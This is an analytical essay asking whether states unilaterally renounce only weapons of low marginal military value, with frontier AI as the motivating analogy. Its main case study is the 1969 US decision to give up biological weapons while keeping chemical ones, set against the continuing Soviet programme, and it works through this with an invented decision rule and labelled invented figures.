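# Do States Give Up Only the Weapons They Can Spare? Military Value, Unilateral Renunciation and the Case of AI

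## What is the claim that states give up only weapons they can spare?

Unilateral renunciation is when a state gives up a weapon, or a weapons activity such as test explosions, without requiring its rivals to do the same. This is puzzling if states compete for security, because a government that disarms alone accepts a risk that its rivals do not share. The usual explanation is that states give up the weapons they can spare and keep the ones they need. If so, we can learn much more from a renunciation about the weapon than about the government's restraint.

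Lawyers and defence analysts have made versions of this claim since at least the 1920s, mostly when writing about treaties. The claim matters to anyone who wants to use the weapons record as a precedent. For example, a government might consider slowing its work on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) while its rivals carried on. Past renunciations would encourage that government only to the extent that earlier governments had given up weapons they valued.

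### What counts as acting alone

Most of the literature deals with arms control, which *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) defines as agreements between states to control the research, development, production, fielding or use of weapons. Such agreements need not be treaties. The paper counts the restraint that the United States and the Soviet Union showed over anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs, though no document required it. Even in a tacit agreement, however, each side holds back on the understanding that the other will, whereas a unilateral renunciation stands even if the rival refuses to follow.

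Their survey contains one clear but small case of unilateral renunciation. In the First World War, Germany issued a bayonet with a serrated edge for sawing wood, which reportedly caused grievous wounds. Germany withdrew it after reports that British and French troops would torture and kill any German soldier they found carrying one.

A moratorium is a declared halt that a state can end at will. A government can declare one alone, and while it lasts it is a weak form of renunciation. The government keeps its laboratories and trained staff, whereas a government that has destroyed a stockpile must rebuild it to reverse its decision. A state might therefore suspend an activity it values too much to abandon for good.

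A state that promises not to use a weapon first keeps its arsenal and can still answer an attack with the same type of weapon. The 1925 Geneva Gas Protocol, a treaty against the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, worked this way for several major powers. Lamberth and Scharre recount in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared before ratifying the protocol that it would no longer bind them if another country broke it. A state can make such a promise even about a weapon it prizes, because the weapon still deters attacks.

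### Four kinds of value

Much of the disagreement about the claim comes from the word "spare", which can mean that a weapon has little absolute military value or little marginal military value. Absolute military value is what a weapon could do for a state that held nothing else. Marginal military value is the security the weapon adds to what the state already gets from everything else it holds. A weapon can have high absolute value but low marginal value if the state has a substitute, which is another weapon or method that does the same military job. For example, a state that can retaliate for a germ attack with nuclear weapons may gain little security from also having germ weapons.

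Invented numbers show how much they can differ. Suppose a state estimates the loss it expects from enemy attack, in arbitrary units, under four different arsenals.

| What the state holds | Expected loss from attack (invented) |
|---|---|
| No deterrent | 100 |
| Germ weapons alone | 40 |
| Nuclear weapons alone | 10 |
| Both | 9.5 |

For a state with no other weapons, germ weapons cut the expected loss from 100 to 40, so their absolute value is 60. For a state that already has nuclear weapons, they cut it from 10 to 9.5, so their marginal value is 0.5. The weapon and the enemy are the same in both cases, but the value differs by a factor of 120. So germ weapons can be valuable even if a particular state can spare them.

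The order in which a state gives up weapons also matters. While the state holds both arsenals, its nuclear weapons have a marginal value of 30.5 (40 minus 9.5). Once it gives up its germ weapons, that value rises to 90. When two weapons do the same job, giving up one makes the other harder to give up, so several easy renunciations don't show that the next will be easy.

Perceived value is what decision-makers believed a weapon was worth when they made their decision, which may differ from its real value. The claim is about choices, so perceived marginal value is what matters. Real value affects only whether the government later regrets the choice. Officials who have given up a weapon have good reason to call it useless afterwards, so evidence of what they believed has to come from documents they wrote before the decision.

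The claim that states give up only weapons they can spare has content only if it concerns marginal military value, because then it could turn out false. Net value is marginal military value minus the weapon's costs, accident risks and political burdens. Saying that states give up weapons whose net value is negative is close to a truism, since it amounts to saying that governments drop what they think is not worth having.

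### A rule for the decision

These quantities fit into a simple rule. A state renounces a weapon when

$$M < C + P + R$$

where $M$ is the security lost (the weapon's perceived marginal value), $C$ is the cost saved, including the risk of accidents, $P$ is the political gain at home and abroad, and $R$ is the security effect of rivals' responses. $R$ is positive if rivals relax or follow suit. It is negative if they read the act as weakness, or build more of the weapon themselves. No government can really express all four in one unit. The rule is useful mainly because it keeps the terms from running together.

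Suppose the nuclear-armed state in the table, for which $M$ is 0.5, would save 0.3 in costs and gain 0.4 politically by giving the weapon up (these numbers are also invented). If rivals do not react, the right-hand side is 0.7, which exceeds $M$, so the state gives the weapon up. If it expects rivals to exploit the gap, so that $R$ is −0.4, the right-hand side falls to 0.3 and it keeps the weapon. A state without nuclear weapons, with the same savings and political gain but an $M$ of 60, would need a reward of more than 59.3 from its rivals to give the weapon up.

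The German bayonet easily fits the claim. An army can cut wood with a saw and stab with an ordinary bayonet, so $M$ was close to zero. $R$ was positive because withdrawing the bayonet removed the enemy's reason for torturing prisoners.

The rule does not require $M$ to be small. A government under heavy public pressure, with a large $P$, could rationally give up a weapon it valued highly. The claim that states give up only what they can spare therefore rests on the empirical assumption that the other terms (costs, political rewards and rivals' goodwill) are seldom large in total compared with a real loss of security.

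### Where the claim comes from

In the 1920s the urgent question was whether law could restrain the bomber. M. W. Royse (1928), in *Aerial Bombardment*, reviewed the conferences on the laws of war since 1856 and concluded that a weapon "will be restricted in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness." He argued that a state can limit its citizens' conflicting interests, but no higher authority exists between countries at war, and the military judges a weapon by its range, mobility and destructiveness alone. Conferences could therefore refine rules that armies already accepted, but failed whenever they tried to restrict something that a participant thought vital. Royse allowed one outside check, which he called social sanction. By this he meant the minimum standards of an age, which might keep an indiscriminate weapon out of use for a time if it violently shocked neutral nations.

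Royse's best evidence comes from weapons whose value changed. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, the powers agreed unanimously to a five-year ban on dropping projectiles from balloons. The free balloon was then practically useless for bombing, and the ban did not restrict experiments. By the second conference, in 1907, the dirigible had arrived and the aeroplane was in sight. Of the great powers, only the United States and Britain ratified the renewed ban. The explosive bullet had a similar history. States banned it at St. Petersburg in 1868, before any army had used it in war. In 1923, after the World War had shown how useful it was in fighting between aircraft, jurists at The Hague drafted rules that permitted it in the air, though no power had ratified them when Royse wrote. These cases are better evidence than a comparison of gas with battleships, because the type of weapon stays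 roughly the same while its usefulness changes.

Royse wrote of "effectiveness", which sounds like a weapon's absolute value, but one of his strongest cases is about marginal value, or how much a weapon adds to the forces a state already has. Privateering, the licensing of private ships to raid enemy trade, added much more to a weak navy than to a strong one. In 1856 Britain and France, which had large navies, condemned it as barbarous. The United States, which had a small navy, refused to give it up unless it received full immunity for private property at sea in exchange.

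The book also contains an early example of a state acting alone, in an introduction by Captain J. O. Fisher of the US Navy. In 1804 the British government hired the American inventor Robert Fulton to develop submarine bombs. On 15 October 1805 he blew up a brig in front of British officials. Six days later Nelson destroyed the French and Spanish fleet at Trafalgar, and Fulton received no further support. Earl St. Vincent had already called the prime minister a fool for encouraging a kind of war that those who commanded the sea did not want and that might deprive them of that command. Fulton's device worked, but Britain dropped it because it offered the strongest navy almost nothing and would have been worth far more to others. Strictly, this was a decision not to develop a weapon, which is easier than giving up one that the armed forces already rely on.

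In his foreword, Royse made a claim broader than the conferences he had studied could support. He wrote that at no time in modern history had an effective weapon been "voluntarily curbed to the disadvantage of the Power possessing the weapon." That claim covers unilateral acts, which Royse had not searched for. He did correctly predict that danger to civilians would not stop the full use of air power, as the Second World War showed.

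af Jochnick and Normand (1994), in *The Legitimation of Violence*, turned the observation into a charge. Writing after the 1991 Gulf War, which had a reputation as the most lawful war ever fought, af Jochnick and Normand argued that states had deliberately written the laws of war to put military necessity ahead of humanitarian values. The explosive bullet of 1868 was, in their view, unreliable and already obsolete when states renounced it. What they add to Royse is a motive. Through law, they argue, states made wartime violence legitimate, and so helped it along. In terms of the decision rule, a government can collect $P$ for giving up a weapon whose $M$ is nil, which makes useless weapons attractive ones to renounce in public. They did not conclude that legal limits on war are hopeless, and their subject is law between states throughout.

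Two American legal scholars then tried to sort weapons systematically. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, compared the history of specific bans, from poison to cluster munitions, and picked out six traits that bear on whether states will accept limits:

- effectiveness;
- novelty;
- how widely armies have deployed the weapon;
- whether military doctors can treat the wounds;
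- how far the weapon upsets the existing military or social order;
- public notoriety.

Watts suggests that effectiveness may be the most important factor, and he divides it into access (reaching enemies whom other weapons cannot reach) and dominance (the ability to win a war). Incendiaries give an attacker access to dug-in troops, and states have accepted limits on their use near civilians but no general ban. Gas and germ aerosols can also get into fortifications, but they linger, cost a lot, act slowly and may blow back on the attacker. Watts judges them far inferior to portable incendiaries, which is an argument from substitutes, although he does not call it one.

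He acknowledges exceptions, because political, cultural or religious factors may outweigh anything about the weapon itself. Armies had deployed landmines and cluster munitions in great numbers before long public campaigns led to treaties banning both. But the United States, Russia and China, which had invested most heavily in these weapons, were especially resistant to the bans. Landmines therefore show that the world can ban a useful weapon, but they are much weaker evidence against the claim when we consider which states gave them up.

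Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, merged Watts's factors with her own into a list of twelve conditions that favour a ban. The first is that the weapon is ineffective, and another is that other means exist to achieve a similar military objective. This separates absolute from marginal value more clearly than earlier writers on the subject did, and her main example shows why the distinction is needed. In the 1990s states banned lasers designed to blind permanently, before anyone had used them in combat. A post on the blog Duck of Minerva describes this as a case of states giving up weapons of "considerable military utility". Crootof accepts that the lasers may be effective but denies that they are uniquely so, because lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily can often serve the same purpose. Both descriptions can be correct, since a weapon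 can have high absolute value and low marginal value. This reconciliation is a little too easy, however, because a determined critic can find a substitute for nearly anything after the event. A substitute should count only if the people who made the decision had it in mind.

### Value against horror

In the fullest recent account, Scharre and Lamberth argue that arms control succeeds when it is both desirable and feasible. Desirability depends on a weapon's perceived military value, weighed against its perceived "horribleness", meaning cruel injuries, indiscriminate effects, or a threat to political and strategic stability. Feasibility depends on how clear the prohibition is, whether armed forces can comply with it, whether states can verify one another's compliance, and how many states have to take part. They say military value matters most to desirability because states' first concern is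 their own security.

They illustrate this with nuclear and chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons cause more suffering, more civilian deaths and lasting environmental damage, so if horror decided which weapons states renounced, nuclear weapons would have gone first. Instead, states have largely renounced chemical weapons, and the nuclear powers have kept their arsenals, because a nuclear weapon gives its owner a decisive advantage that gas does not. The comparison is a good one because horror and military value predict different outcomes, and what states did matches military value. But the two weapons also differ in many other ways, including how many states can build them.

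Scharre and Lamberth also warn against the slogan that only useless weapons get banned. They point out that gas has some military value, because the mere threat of it forces enemy troops into masks and protective suits, which slow them down, narrow their vision and worsen their aim. If military value were all that mattered, they argue, far more states would use gas. They attribute the restraint to the suffering gas causes and to fear that an adversary would reply in kind. The second reason complicates their point, because the risk of retaliation reduces the military advantage a state can expect from using gas first.

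Half of Lamberth and Scharre's framework does not apply to a state acting alone, since a government that requires nothing of its rivals has no need to verify their compliance or count how many have joined. Such a government also loses reciprocity, which they regard as the main force sustaining restraint. They cite the political scientist James Morrow, who studied violations of the laws of war in 48 interstate wars between 1900 and 1991. He found that a violation by one side almost always brought violations by the other, and concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare." His evidence concerns armies at war whose enemy has just broken the rules, and a peacetime government retiring a weapon is under much less pressure.

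The treaty record is decent evidence that a weapon's value affects whether states give it up, but weak evidence about what one state will do by itself. A treaty also takes the weapon away from rivals, so it offers a larger $R$ than a state can count on when it acts alone. If a particular state gives up only low-value weapons even on those terms, it should be less willing still to give up valuable ones alone. The same reasoning fails for a particular weapon, because a treaty needs the consent of the state that values the weapon most, as Britain and France found with the United States in 1856. A government acting alone needs only its own consent, so it may give up, with little loss, a weapon that no treaty could ban because another state depends on it.

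### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that states give up only weapons they can spare may mean any of three things, and evidence that refutes one would not refute the others.

The weakest version of the claim is that the lower a weapon's perceived marginal value, the more likely a state is to renounce it. Royse's "more or less" and Watts's cautious ranking of effectiveness fit this version. Because it describes a tendency, no single case can refute it. To refute it, a researcher would have to collect weapons that states kept as well as weapons they gave up, estimate from earlier documents what leaders thought each was worth, and find that states renounced prized and marginal weapons at the same rate. If states had given up 5 of 50 low-value weapons and 5 of 50 high-value ones, the tendency would be false. A list of only the ten renunciations could not show whether the tendency holds,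 because it omits the ninety weapons that states kept. Such a list also invites a selection effect, because the factor under study may influence which cases appear on it. If low value makes renunciation possible, the list will consist mostly of low-value weapons and will be a poor guide to how states treat valuable ones.

In a much stronger version of the claim, low value is a necessary condition, so no state gives up a weapon that it values at the margin. Royse's foreword comes close to this position, and Scharre and Lamberth reject the equivalent claim about bans. One counterexample would refute the stronger version, but it would have to meet several conditions. The leaders must have believed beforehand that the weapon added substantially to their security and that no substitute would do the same job. They must have actually given it up rather than stored it, and done so without coercion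 and without requiring a rival to do the same. Blinding lasers fail two of these conditions, since states acted by treaty and had dazzlers as a substitute.

On the remaining version of the claim, low value is sufficient, so leaders will get rid of a weapon once they see that it adds little. The decision rule gives a reason to doubt this, because a state may keep a weapon with a tiny $M$ if it costs little to keep or if rivals would take its removal for weakness. One state that knowingly kept a weapon of little marginal value would refute the claim, but such a case is hard to establish because a government that keeps a weapon may rate it higher than outsiders do. Germ weapons are a useful test, because the United States renounced them in 1969 and the Soviet Union, which had a nuclear arsenal of its own, went on to build more. Low value is not sufficient if Soviet leaders thought germ weapons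 added little to that arsenal, but if they thought the weapons added a lot, perceived value could still explain both decisions.

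## Why did the United States give up germ weapons in 1969 while the Soviet Union built more?

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, which use germs to infect people, animals or crops. He did not require the Soviet Union to do the same. The government has since declassified much of the review that led to his announcement, so we can read what officials thought germ weapons were worth before they had a decision to defend.

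### A review prompted by criticism

On 30 April 1969 Melvin Laird, Nixon's secretary of defense, urged Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, to have the National Security Council (the president's committee on foreign and defence policy) study chemical and biological warfare at once. Wampler (2001), in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, a guide to the declassified papers, says Laird asked because he expected criticism of these programmes to grow. On 28 May Kissinger ordered the review in National Security Study Memorandum 59 (NSSM 59), directing the departments and agencies concerned to examine the threat from such weapons, their usefulness and the policy the country should adopt.

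*US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969) attributes the criticism to accidents in testing and transport, American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, new disarmament proposals abroad and threatened restrictions in Congress. It was the final report of the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group, which carried out the order.

They also found that the country had never fully worked out what its germ weapons were for. A 1959 policy paper said the United States would use chemical and biological weapons wherever they made its forces more effective, but the government withdrew it in January 1963. In November 1966, three years before Nixon's decision, the secretary of defense still proposed that the country stay ready to use them, because a credible capability could deter an enemy from using its own.

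### What the arsenal held

The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group found that the United States had no large stock of powdered germs for use against people and only eight aircraft spray devices to spread them. The military had approved a germ warhead for its Sergeant missile but had not produced it in quantity. At a planning meeting in October, Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, speaking for the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services), said the country had no militarily significant quantity of lethal germs. An inventory that Laird sent to Nixon the following July included 220 pounds of anthrax.

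Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in biological weapons, described a more formidable arsenal in *Biological warfare*, his Issues in Science and Technology review of Ed Regis's history of the programme. He wrote that by the late 1960s the army had five disease agents and two toxins, and had loaded large volumes of them into bomblets and spray tanks. The accounts may differ partly because the officials were counting only dry powder. Weight is also a poor measure of a germ stockpile's power, since a small amount can infect people across hundreds of square miles.

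The whole biological programme cost $36.4 million a year, of which $29.4 million went on research, development and testing. Research spending had peaked at $39 million in the 1964 budget, and the Defense Department had cut it well before Nixon took office. Germs decay, so the military had to keep replacing them. It replaced 16 tons of wheat rust, a fungus for destroying crops, each year at a cost of $800,000. Replacement stopped in August 1969 pending the review. The cost saved by giving the weapon up ($C$ in the decision rule) was trivial for a superpower, so money can't explain the decision. But the shrinking budget suggests that defence officials already ranked germ weapons low.

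### The case that germs added little

In the summer of 1969 the President's Science Advisory Committee recommended that the United States renounce all offensive germ warfare and destroy its stocks. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, endorsed the recommendation in a memorandum to Kissinger on 22 October.

Eight days later Kissinger chaired a meeting of the Review Group, the senior officials who prepared questions for the National Security Council. The council's minutes, *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), summarize the scientific objections. Vincent McRae of the Office of Science and Technology said that commanders would rarely choose germs, because infections take time to develop and people respond to them unpredictably. He added that the government had little data on how well germs would work even against an isolated island.

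The National Security Council staff had prepared a ten-page summary for the meeting, and it contains the review's most quoted judgement, that lethal germ weapons "have no clearly defined military utility." The staff gave several reasons:

- Germs are unreliable, and an attacker cannot be confident of confining them to the target.
- They would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear exchange.
- They are too slow for retaliation. The victim must first recognise an outbreak as an attack, then deliver a counterattack, then wait for the enemy population to fall ill.

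The argument that germ weapons were redundant applies only to a country with nuclear weapons, whereas their unreliability and slowness made them less useful to any country. Redundancy is therefore an argument about marginal military value, meaning what a weapon adds to those a country already has. US officials made this argument before the decision. Ronald Spiers of the State Department said he could imagine the United States using germs first, almost as a strategic weapon, but thought it would by then be using nuclear weapons too. Kissinger asked why it would need germs in that case.

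The council staff were equally doubtful about incapacitating germs, which are meant to sicken rather than kill. They thought these germs had no deterrent value and offered no significant advantage except in a surprise first attack on a poor, unprepared country that could not escalate.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and former colleague of Kissinger's who gave him studies of the weapons, had made the strategic argument to Congress on the day Laird requested the review. His testimony appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* as *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*. Senator William Fulbright asked whether the Soviet Union might find it simpler to send anthrax than nuclear missiles. Meselson replied that days would pass between the attack and the first deaths and that germs do not damage missiles, so the United States could launch its entire nuclear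 force in return.

Another senator, Stuart Symington, objected that the Americans might not know who had attacked them. Meselson accepted that but said the attacker could not count on staying unidentified, and would face an intact nuclear arsenal if the Americans guessed correctly. He also did not think the lightness of germs was much of an advantage. A missile weighs far more than its warhead, and nuclear warheads were already compact, so a lighter payload would save little weight.

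### The Joint Chiefs' case

Only the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep a full germ capability. Vannoy told the Review Group that germs would be highly effective against civilians, and that a commander who wanted less destruction, for example in Western Europe, might prefer them to nuclear weapons. Kissinger asked how anyone could be sure that an epidemic there would not spread to Eastern Europe. Vannoy replied that the population could be prepared.

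When asked how the United States might use incapacitating germs first, Vannoy described attacking an island with an agent that would cause a high fever within two to four days and keep people ill for a week or more. He admitted that it would probably kill some children and elderly or sick people. He also argued that defensive research was impossible without offensive research, because scientists needed the weapons to test the defences. His colleagues partly accepted this, and the final policy allowed whatever offensive study the defences required.

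Vannoy's best argument was that if the superpowers agreed to strict limits on nuclear weapons, the United States might face a strong Soviet germ arsenal and have none of its own. The country could spare its germ weapons only while it had plenty of nuclear weapons, so giving them up was also a bet that it would keep its nuclear arsenal. The objection has some force, but it depended on a possible treaty, and the case for giving up germ weapons rested on the nuclear arsenal that already existed.

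Vannoy expected the chiefs' staff to recommend that General Earle Wheeler, their chairman, take this argument to the full council. He was firmer on gas, saying the chiefs would fight to keep a lethal capability. When the council met on 18 November, it mainly discussed chemical warfare, according to the editorial summary in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. A week later Nixon decided against the chiefs on germ weapons but let them keep a stock of gas. The balance of the discussion suggests that Wheeler yielded on germ weapons, which he valued less than gas.

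### Why the same review kept gas

NSSM 59 covered both germ and gas weapons, which makes it a much more useful test than a single renunciation would be. The same president judged both in the same month, with the same advisers and amid the same public disgust. The Geneva Protocol, which the United States had signed but not ratified, prohibited the use of either.

| | Germ weapons | Lethal chemical weapons |
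|---|---|---|
| Time to take effect | Days | Very short |
| Main use, in the officials' view | Killing populations | Battlefield retaliation |
| Soviet capability, as they judged it | Able to develop one; intelligence weak | Stronger than NATO's in Europe |
| American stock | Small; eight spray devices | About 30,000 tons of agent |
| Could nuclear weapons replace them? | Most officials thought so | Officials disagreed |
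| Decision | Destroy | Keep for retaliation |

The case for keeping gas was that an army under chemical attack has to fight in masks and heavy protective clothing, and if it can reply with gas, it forces the same handicap on its attacker. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group also had good indications that Soviet plans for general nuclear war assigned chemical warheads to about a third of the Soviet army's tactical missiles and rockets.

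Laird therefore favoured keeping chemical weapons as a deterrent. He proposed to destroy old stocks such as mustard gas, leave existing stocks in West Germany, and make no new weapons until the military had developed binary ones, which officials did not expect before 1974. Binary weapons are shells or bombs that mix two fairly harmless chemicals after firing.

Gas had its own weaknesses, however. The National Security Council staff pointed out that an army using gas might have to wear masks and suits whether or not its enemy replied. They added that the case for gas assumed a war in Europe with chemical but no nuclear weapons, and that its supporters had not adequately considered how likely such a war was. Kissinger thought it inconceivable that the United States would rely on gas if an enemy attacked it in Western Europe. Vannoy himself said that American stocks were inadequate for retaliation.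 Critics of gas could therefore argue, as critics of germs did, that nuclear weapons made it redundant. This persuaded nearly everyone about germs but not about gas, for which officials saw a separate battlefield job. (How well gas had actually done that job in past wars is a separate question.)

The contrast was smaller than the budgets make it look. The chemical programme was to get $172 million, nearly five times as much as the biological one, but none of this was for buying lethal gas, and $67 million was for herbicides and riot-control agents and weapons.

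Domestic politics alone would probably have led the United States to give up chemical weapons first, because they caused most of the public anger. A nerve-gas test in Utah had killed thousands of sheep in 1968, and the United States was spraying herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam. Nixon instead gave up germ weapons, which his advisers ranked lower in military value, as the weak version of the claim predicts. The comparison isn't perfect, because the Soviet Union was known to hold a great deal of gas, which made gas look both more useful and riskier to give up.

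### Field trials that showed germs could work

Nixon told the public that germ weapons were unpredictable and might be uncontrollable. Tucker called the official reasons "demonstrably false". He wrote that in 1964 the military ran 20 night trials in the mid-Pacific, called Operation Shady Grove. A Skyhawk attack aircraft released infectious bacteria upwind of five tugboats, which carried caged monkeys and were spread out up to 100 miles downwind. In the largest trial, a cloud 32 miles long drifted more than 60 miles before it stopped being infectious. If its long side faced the wind, it passed over more than 1,900 square miles.

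Tucker also dismissed the fear of a global epidemic, because none of the agents in the arsenal spread from person to person. Meselson agreed that the military would choose diseases it believed did not spread, but warned that a massive release would create conditions unknown in nature. Germs might pass through people, insects or birds and become more contagious. He thought nobody could confidently estimate this risk, and that an attack meant to kill might also kill very few people. Trials on monkeys at sea could show how far a cloud would travel, but they left much of the uncertainty about its effects on people unresolved.

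It is unclear how much the trials influenced the review. The declassified minutes for 30 October, which are partly censored, record no mention of them in the discussion of germ weapons. Henry Loomis of the US Information Agency did say that American experiments showed germs would be extremely effective in air-conditioned buildings. His remark didn't change the argument, and a report on the Pacific trials might not have changed it either. The trials were evidence of germ weapons' absolute military value, but their marginal value was small because the United States already had weapons that could destroy a city within minutes, and germs would have killed the same people more slowly. The trials do refute the simpler explanation that the country gave up germ weapons because they didn't work.

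### A cheap weapon for weaker states

If germs could kill on that scale, they might be very useful to a state without nuclear weapons. Meselson told the senators that germ weapons were "useless and foolish" as major strategic threats between nuclear powers, but had certain advantages for poor and small countries. Senator Clifford Case asked whether a country with no nuclear arsenal could use them to deter a first strike, and Meselson agreed it could.

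Everyone at the Review Group meeting accepted that a country can acquire germ weapons before nuclear ones. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group likewise warned that a state with even limited modern industry could build crude chemical and biological weapons at modest cost. The United States therefore had a reason to discourage germ weapons everywhere, since their spread would erode the advantage it drew from expensive nuclear forces. Earl St. Vincent had objected to Fulton's submarine bombs on much the same grounds.

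Tucker thought it plausible that American planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb" and that Nixon wanted to persuade other governments that germ weapons were not worth the effort, a message Tucker called misleading. If Tucker is right, that is another reason to trust the secret papers over the public statements. The council staff wrote the papers for colleagues, not for foreign governments, and they also found little use for American germ weapons.

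The argument also means that $R$ in the decision rule has to include the responses of states that might become rivals later. An American renunciation could improve American security even if Moscow ignored it, provided that it discouraged poorer countries from seeking germ weapons. Tucker believed that many more states would have sought them if the United States had kept its own. This is possible, but nobody can know how many would have done so.

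### Protecting gas and the war in Vietnam

Laird also had a reason to separate germ weapons from chemical ones, because he wanted to modernise the chemical arsenal and germ warfare was unpopular. In the summer of 1969, well before the review was finished, he told his staff to stop using the term "CBW", short for chemical and biological warfare, because it lumped the two programmes together. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which set out Nixon's decisions, made this official policy in its opening. In December Laird explained the separation in a memorandum that compared the deterrent value of the two programmes and mentioned the "potential humanitarian dividends" of using separate names.

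The British government had proposed a treaty that banned germ weapons alone. According to Spiers, the proposal had little support abroad, mainly because it separated germs from gas. That separation suited Washington, which could back the treaty without putting its own gas weapons at risk. Nixon associated the United States with the British draft when he announced his decision. He also sent the Geneva Protocol to the Senate, while his government maintained that the protocol did not cover tear gas or herbicides.

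Tucker thought Nixon may have hoped to deflect criticism of Vietnam while keeping the option to modernise American chemical weapons, which the Pentagon considered more important than germ weapons. The White House did see a political benefit. According to a diary entry that Wampler cites, Nixon had Kissinger tell the staff that President Johnson could not have achieved such a result. DuBridge had urged wide publicity to overcome public cynicism about American policy. By December he reported a favourable response but warned that the government still needed an answer to critics of tear gas and herbicides.

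So $P$, the political gain, was clearly positive and may well explain why Nixon acted when he did. It doesn't follow that he would have given up something he valued to get it. If Laird and Nixon saw giving up germ weapons as a concession that would protect gas, they must have considered germ weapons the smaller loss. But a state may keep a low-value weapon for years if nobody complains about it. Officials could have made most of their arguments about incubation and redundancy several years earlier, when the United States already had a large nuclear arsenal, but by 1969 they also had critics to answer.

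### The toxins that the military wanted to keep

Toxins are poisons that living organisms produce, but they cannot multiply or spread from person to person, so they did not fit clearly into either the biological or the chemical programme. The army held 23,000 cartridges of lethal botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of staphylococcal enterotoxin, which incapacitates people. In December 1969 Michael Guhin of the council staff advised Kissinger to class toxins as chemicals and to decide whether to keep them based on their usefulness as chemical weapons. DuBridge agreed with the classification. If Nixon had followed the logic of his November decision, he might have kept at least the toxins that the military considered promising.

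According to Guhin, the Joint Chiefs thought only the incapacitant was worth further research, but they wanted to keep the right to develop and stockpile toxins of any origin. The Defense Department's civilian leaders favoured research on making toxins by chemical synthesis, which the United States could not yet do. On 20 February 1970 Nixon overruled the chiefs again. He gave up the production, stockpiling and retaliatory use of all toxins, however they were made, and allowed only defensive research.

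Politics probably mattered more in the decision on toxins than in the November decision on germ weapons. In December the *New York Times* reported a disagreement within the government over whether the president's announcement covered toxins. A paper, "What Policy for Toxins?", was circulating privately by January, according to the Meselson Archive's *Nixon biological weapons decision*, and the *Congressional Record* reprinted it two days before Nixon signed his order. If Nixon had kept poisons grown from bacteria after promising to abandon germ warfare, many people would have doubted the promise.

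The toxin decision is therefore hard to square with the view that perceived military value settled everything. The usual objections to germ weapons were weaker for toxins, and the government itself classified toxins with the weapons it was keeping. But the decision is far from disproving the strong version of the claim, that no state gives up a weapon it believes adds to what its other weapons can do. The chiefs saw promise in one incapacitating toxin, which still needed research, and the army already had nerve gas for killing. Nixon gave up a possible future weapon, and nothing in the papers suggests that he believed American security depended on it.

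The CIA did not fully comply. In 1975 Senate investigators found that it had kept a small stock of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax and some shellfish toxin. The agency had worked with the army's germ laboratory since 1952 and had gathered such agents to assassinate foreign leaders. The argument that nuclear weapons made germ weapons redundant had persuaded Kissinger's officials, but it did not apply to covert killing, for which a poison that leaves little trace is useful and a nuclear weapon is not. That may be why the CIA kept part of the stock, although careless or disobedient employees could also account for it.

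### What the Soviet Union did

American intelligence on Soviet germ warfare was poor in 1969. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group reported that Soviet interest in possible agents was well documented and that the Soviet Union had everything it needed to develop an offensive capability. It thought the Soviets were unlikely to use germs at the start of a strategic attack, because their own population was vulnerable, but might use them later in a general war. The analysts also supposed that Soviet commanders considered germs ineffective in many tactical situations, effective in some, and especially suitable for secret delivery, which was roughly the analysts' own view. The National Security Council staff wrote that no country was known to consider germ warfare an important part of its security. Kissinger told the Review Group that a Czech chemist had described a major effort under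 way, but he was not sure whether the chemist meant germs or gas.

The Soviet Union started a germ-weapons programme in 1928, fourteen years before the United States, and Tucker wrote that it later grew far larger and broader than any other country's. Moscow joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, but secretly continued its programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped at Sverdlovsk, in what Wampler calls the deadliest accident in any germ-warfare programme of the Cold War. After the Soviet Union collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted that the offensive programme had run throughout the Cold War, according to the New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future*.

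Soviet motives are much harder to establish because historians have no Soviet records as full as the NSSM 59 papers. One likely motive was suspicion. Soviet documents that American analysts had obtained by 1969 showed that Moscow expected NATO to use germs in a war. In 1964 the retired head of the American programme had said publicly that a cloud of brucellosis bacteria over the Soviet Union could halt an invasion of Western Europe. After 1969 the United States continued defensive research, some of it secret, which outsiders could not easily distinguish from weapons work. The discovery of the CIA's stock then gave Soviet officials evidence that the Americans had not destroyed everything. Wampler thinks such revelations were probably an important motive for the Soviet programme.

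Suspicion of American cheating can explain at most part of the Soviet programme, which began before the United States had one. The Soviet Union was also already violating the convention when the CIA's stock came to light in 1975. Fear of cheating may have kept the programme going or helped it grow, but Soviet leaders must have had other reasons for starting it.

### Why two nuclear powers decided differently

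By 1969 both countries had large nuclear arsenals. If a nuclear deterrent made germ weapons redundant for one, it should apparently have done the same for the other. The Soviet government's decision to keep them has at least two possible explanations.

Soviet leaders may have seen a higher marginal value, $M$, in germ weapons than American leaders did. American analysts thought Moscow might use them in a general war, after the opening strikes. A government that plans to keep fighting after a nuclear exchange could see military uses for germ weapons that its remaining missiles would not serve, and could also value them for sabotage. Whether one weapon can substitute for another depends partly on the war a government expects to fight, so an outsider cannot tell which weapons each side can spare just by comparing their arsenals.

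The other explanation works even if both states place the same military value on the weapons. In the earlier invented example, a nuclear-armed state gave up germ weapons because savings of 0.3 and a political gain of 0.4 outweighed an $M$ of 0.5. Suppose a second state assigns the weapons the same military value and cost but runs its programme in secret. No journalist or legislator is asking about the weapons, so the political gain from destroying them is zero. The right-hand side of the rule falls to 0.3, which is less than $M$, so the second state keeps them. It can even gain some political credit by signing a treaty and breaking it.

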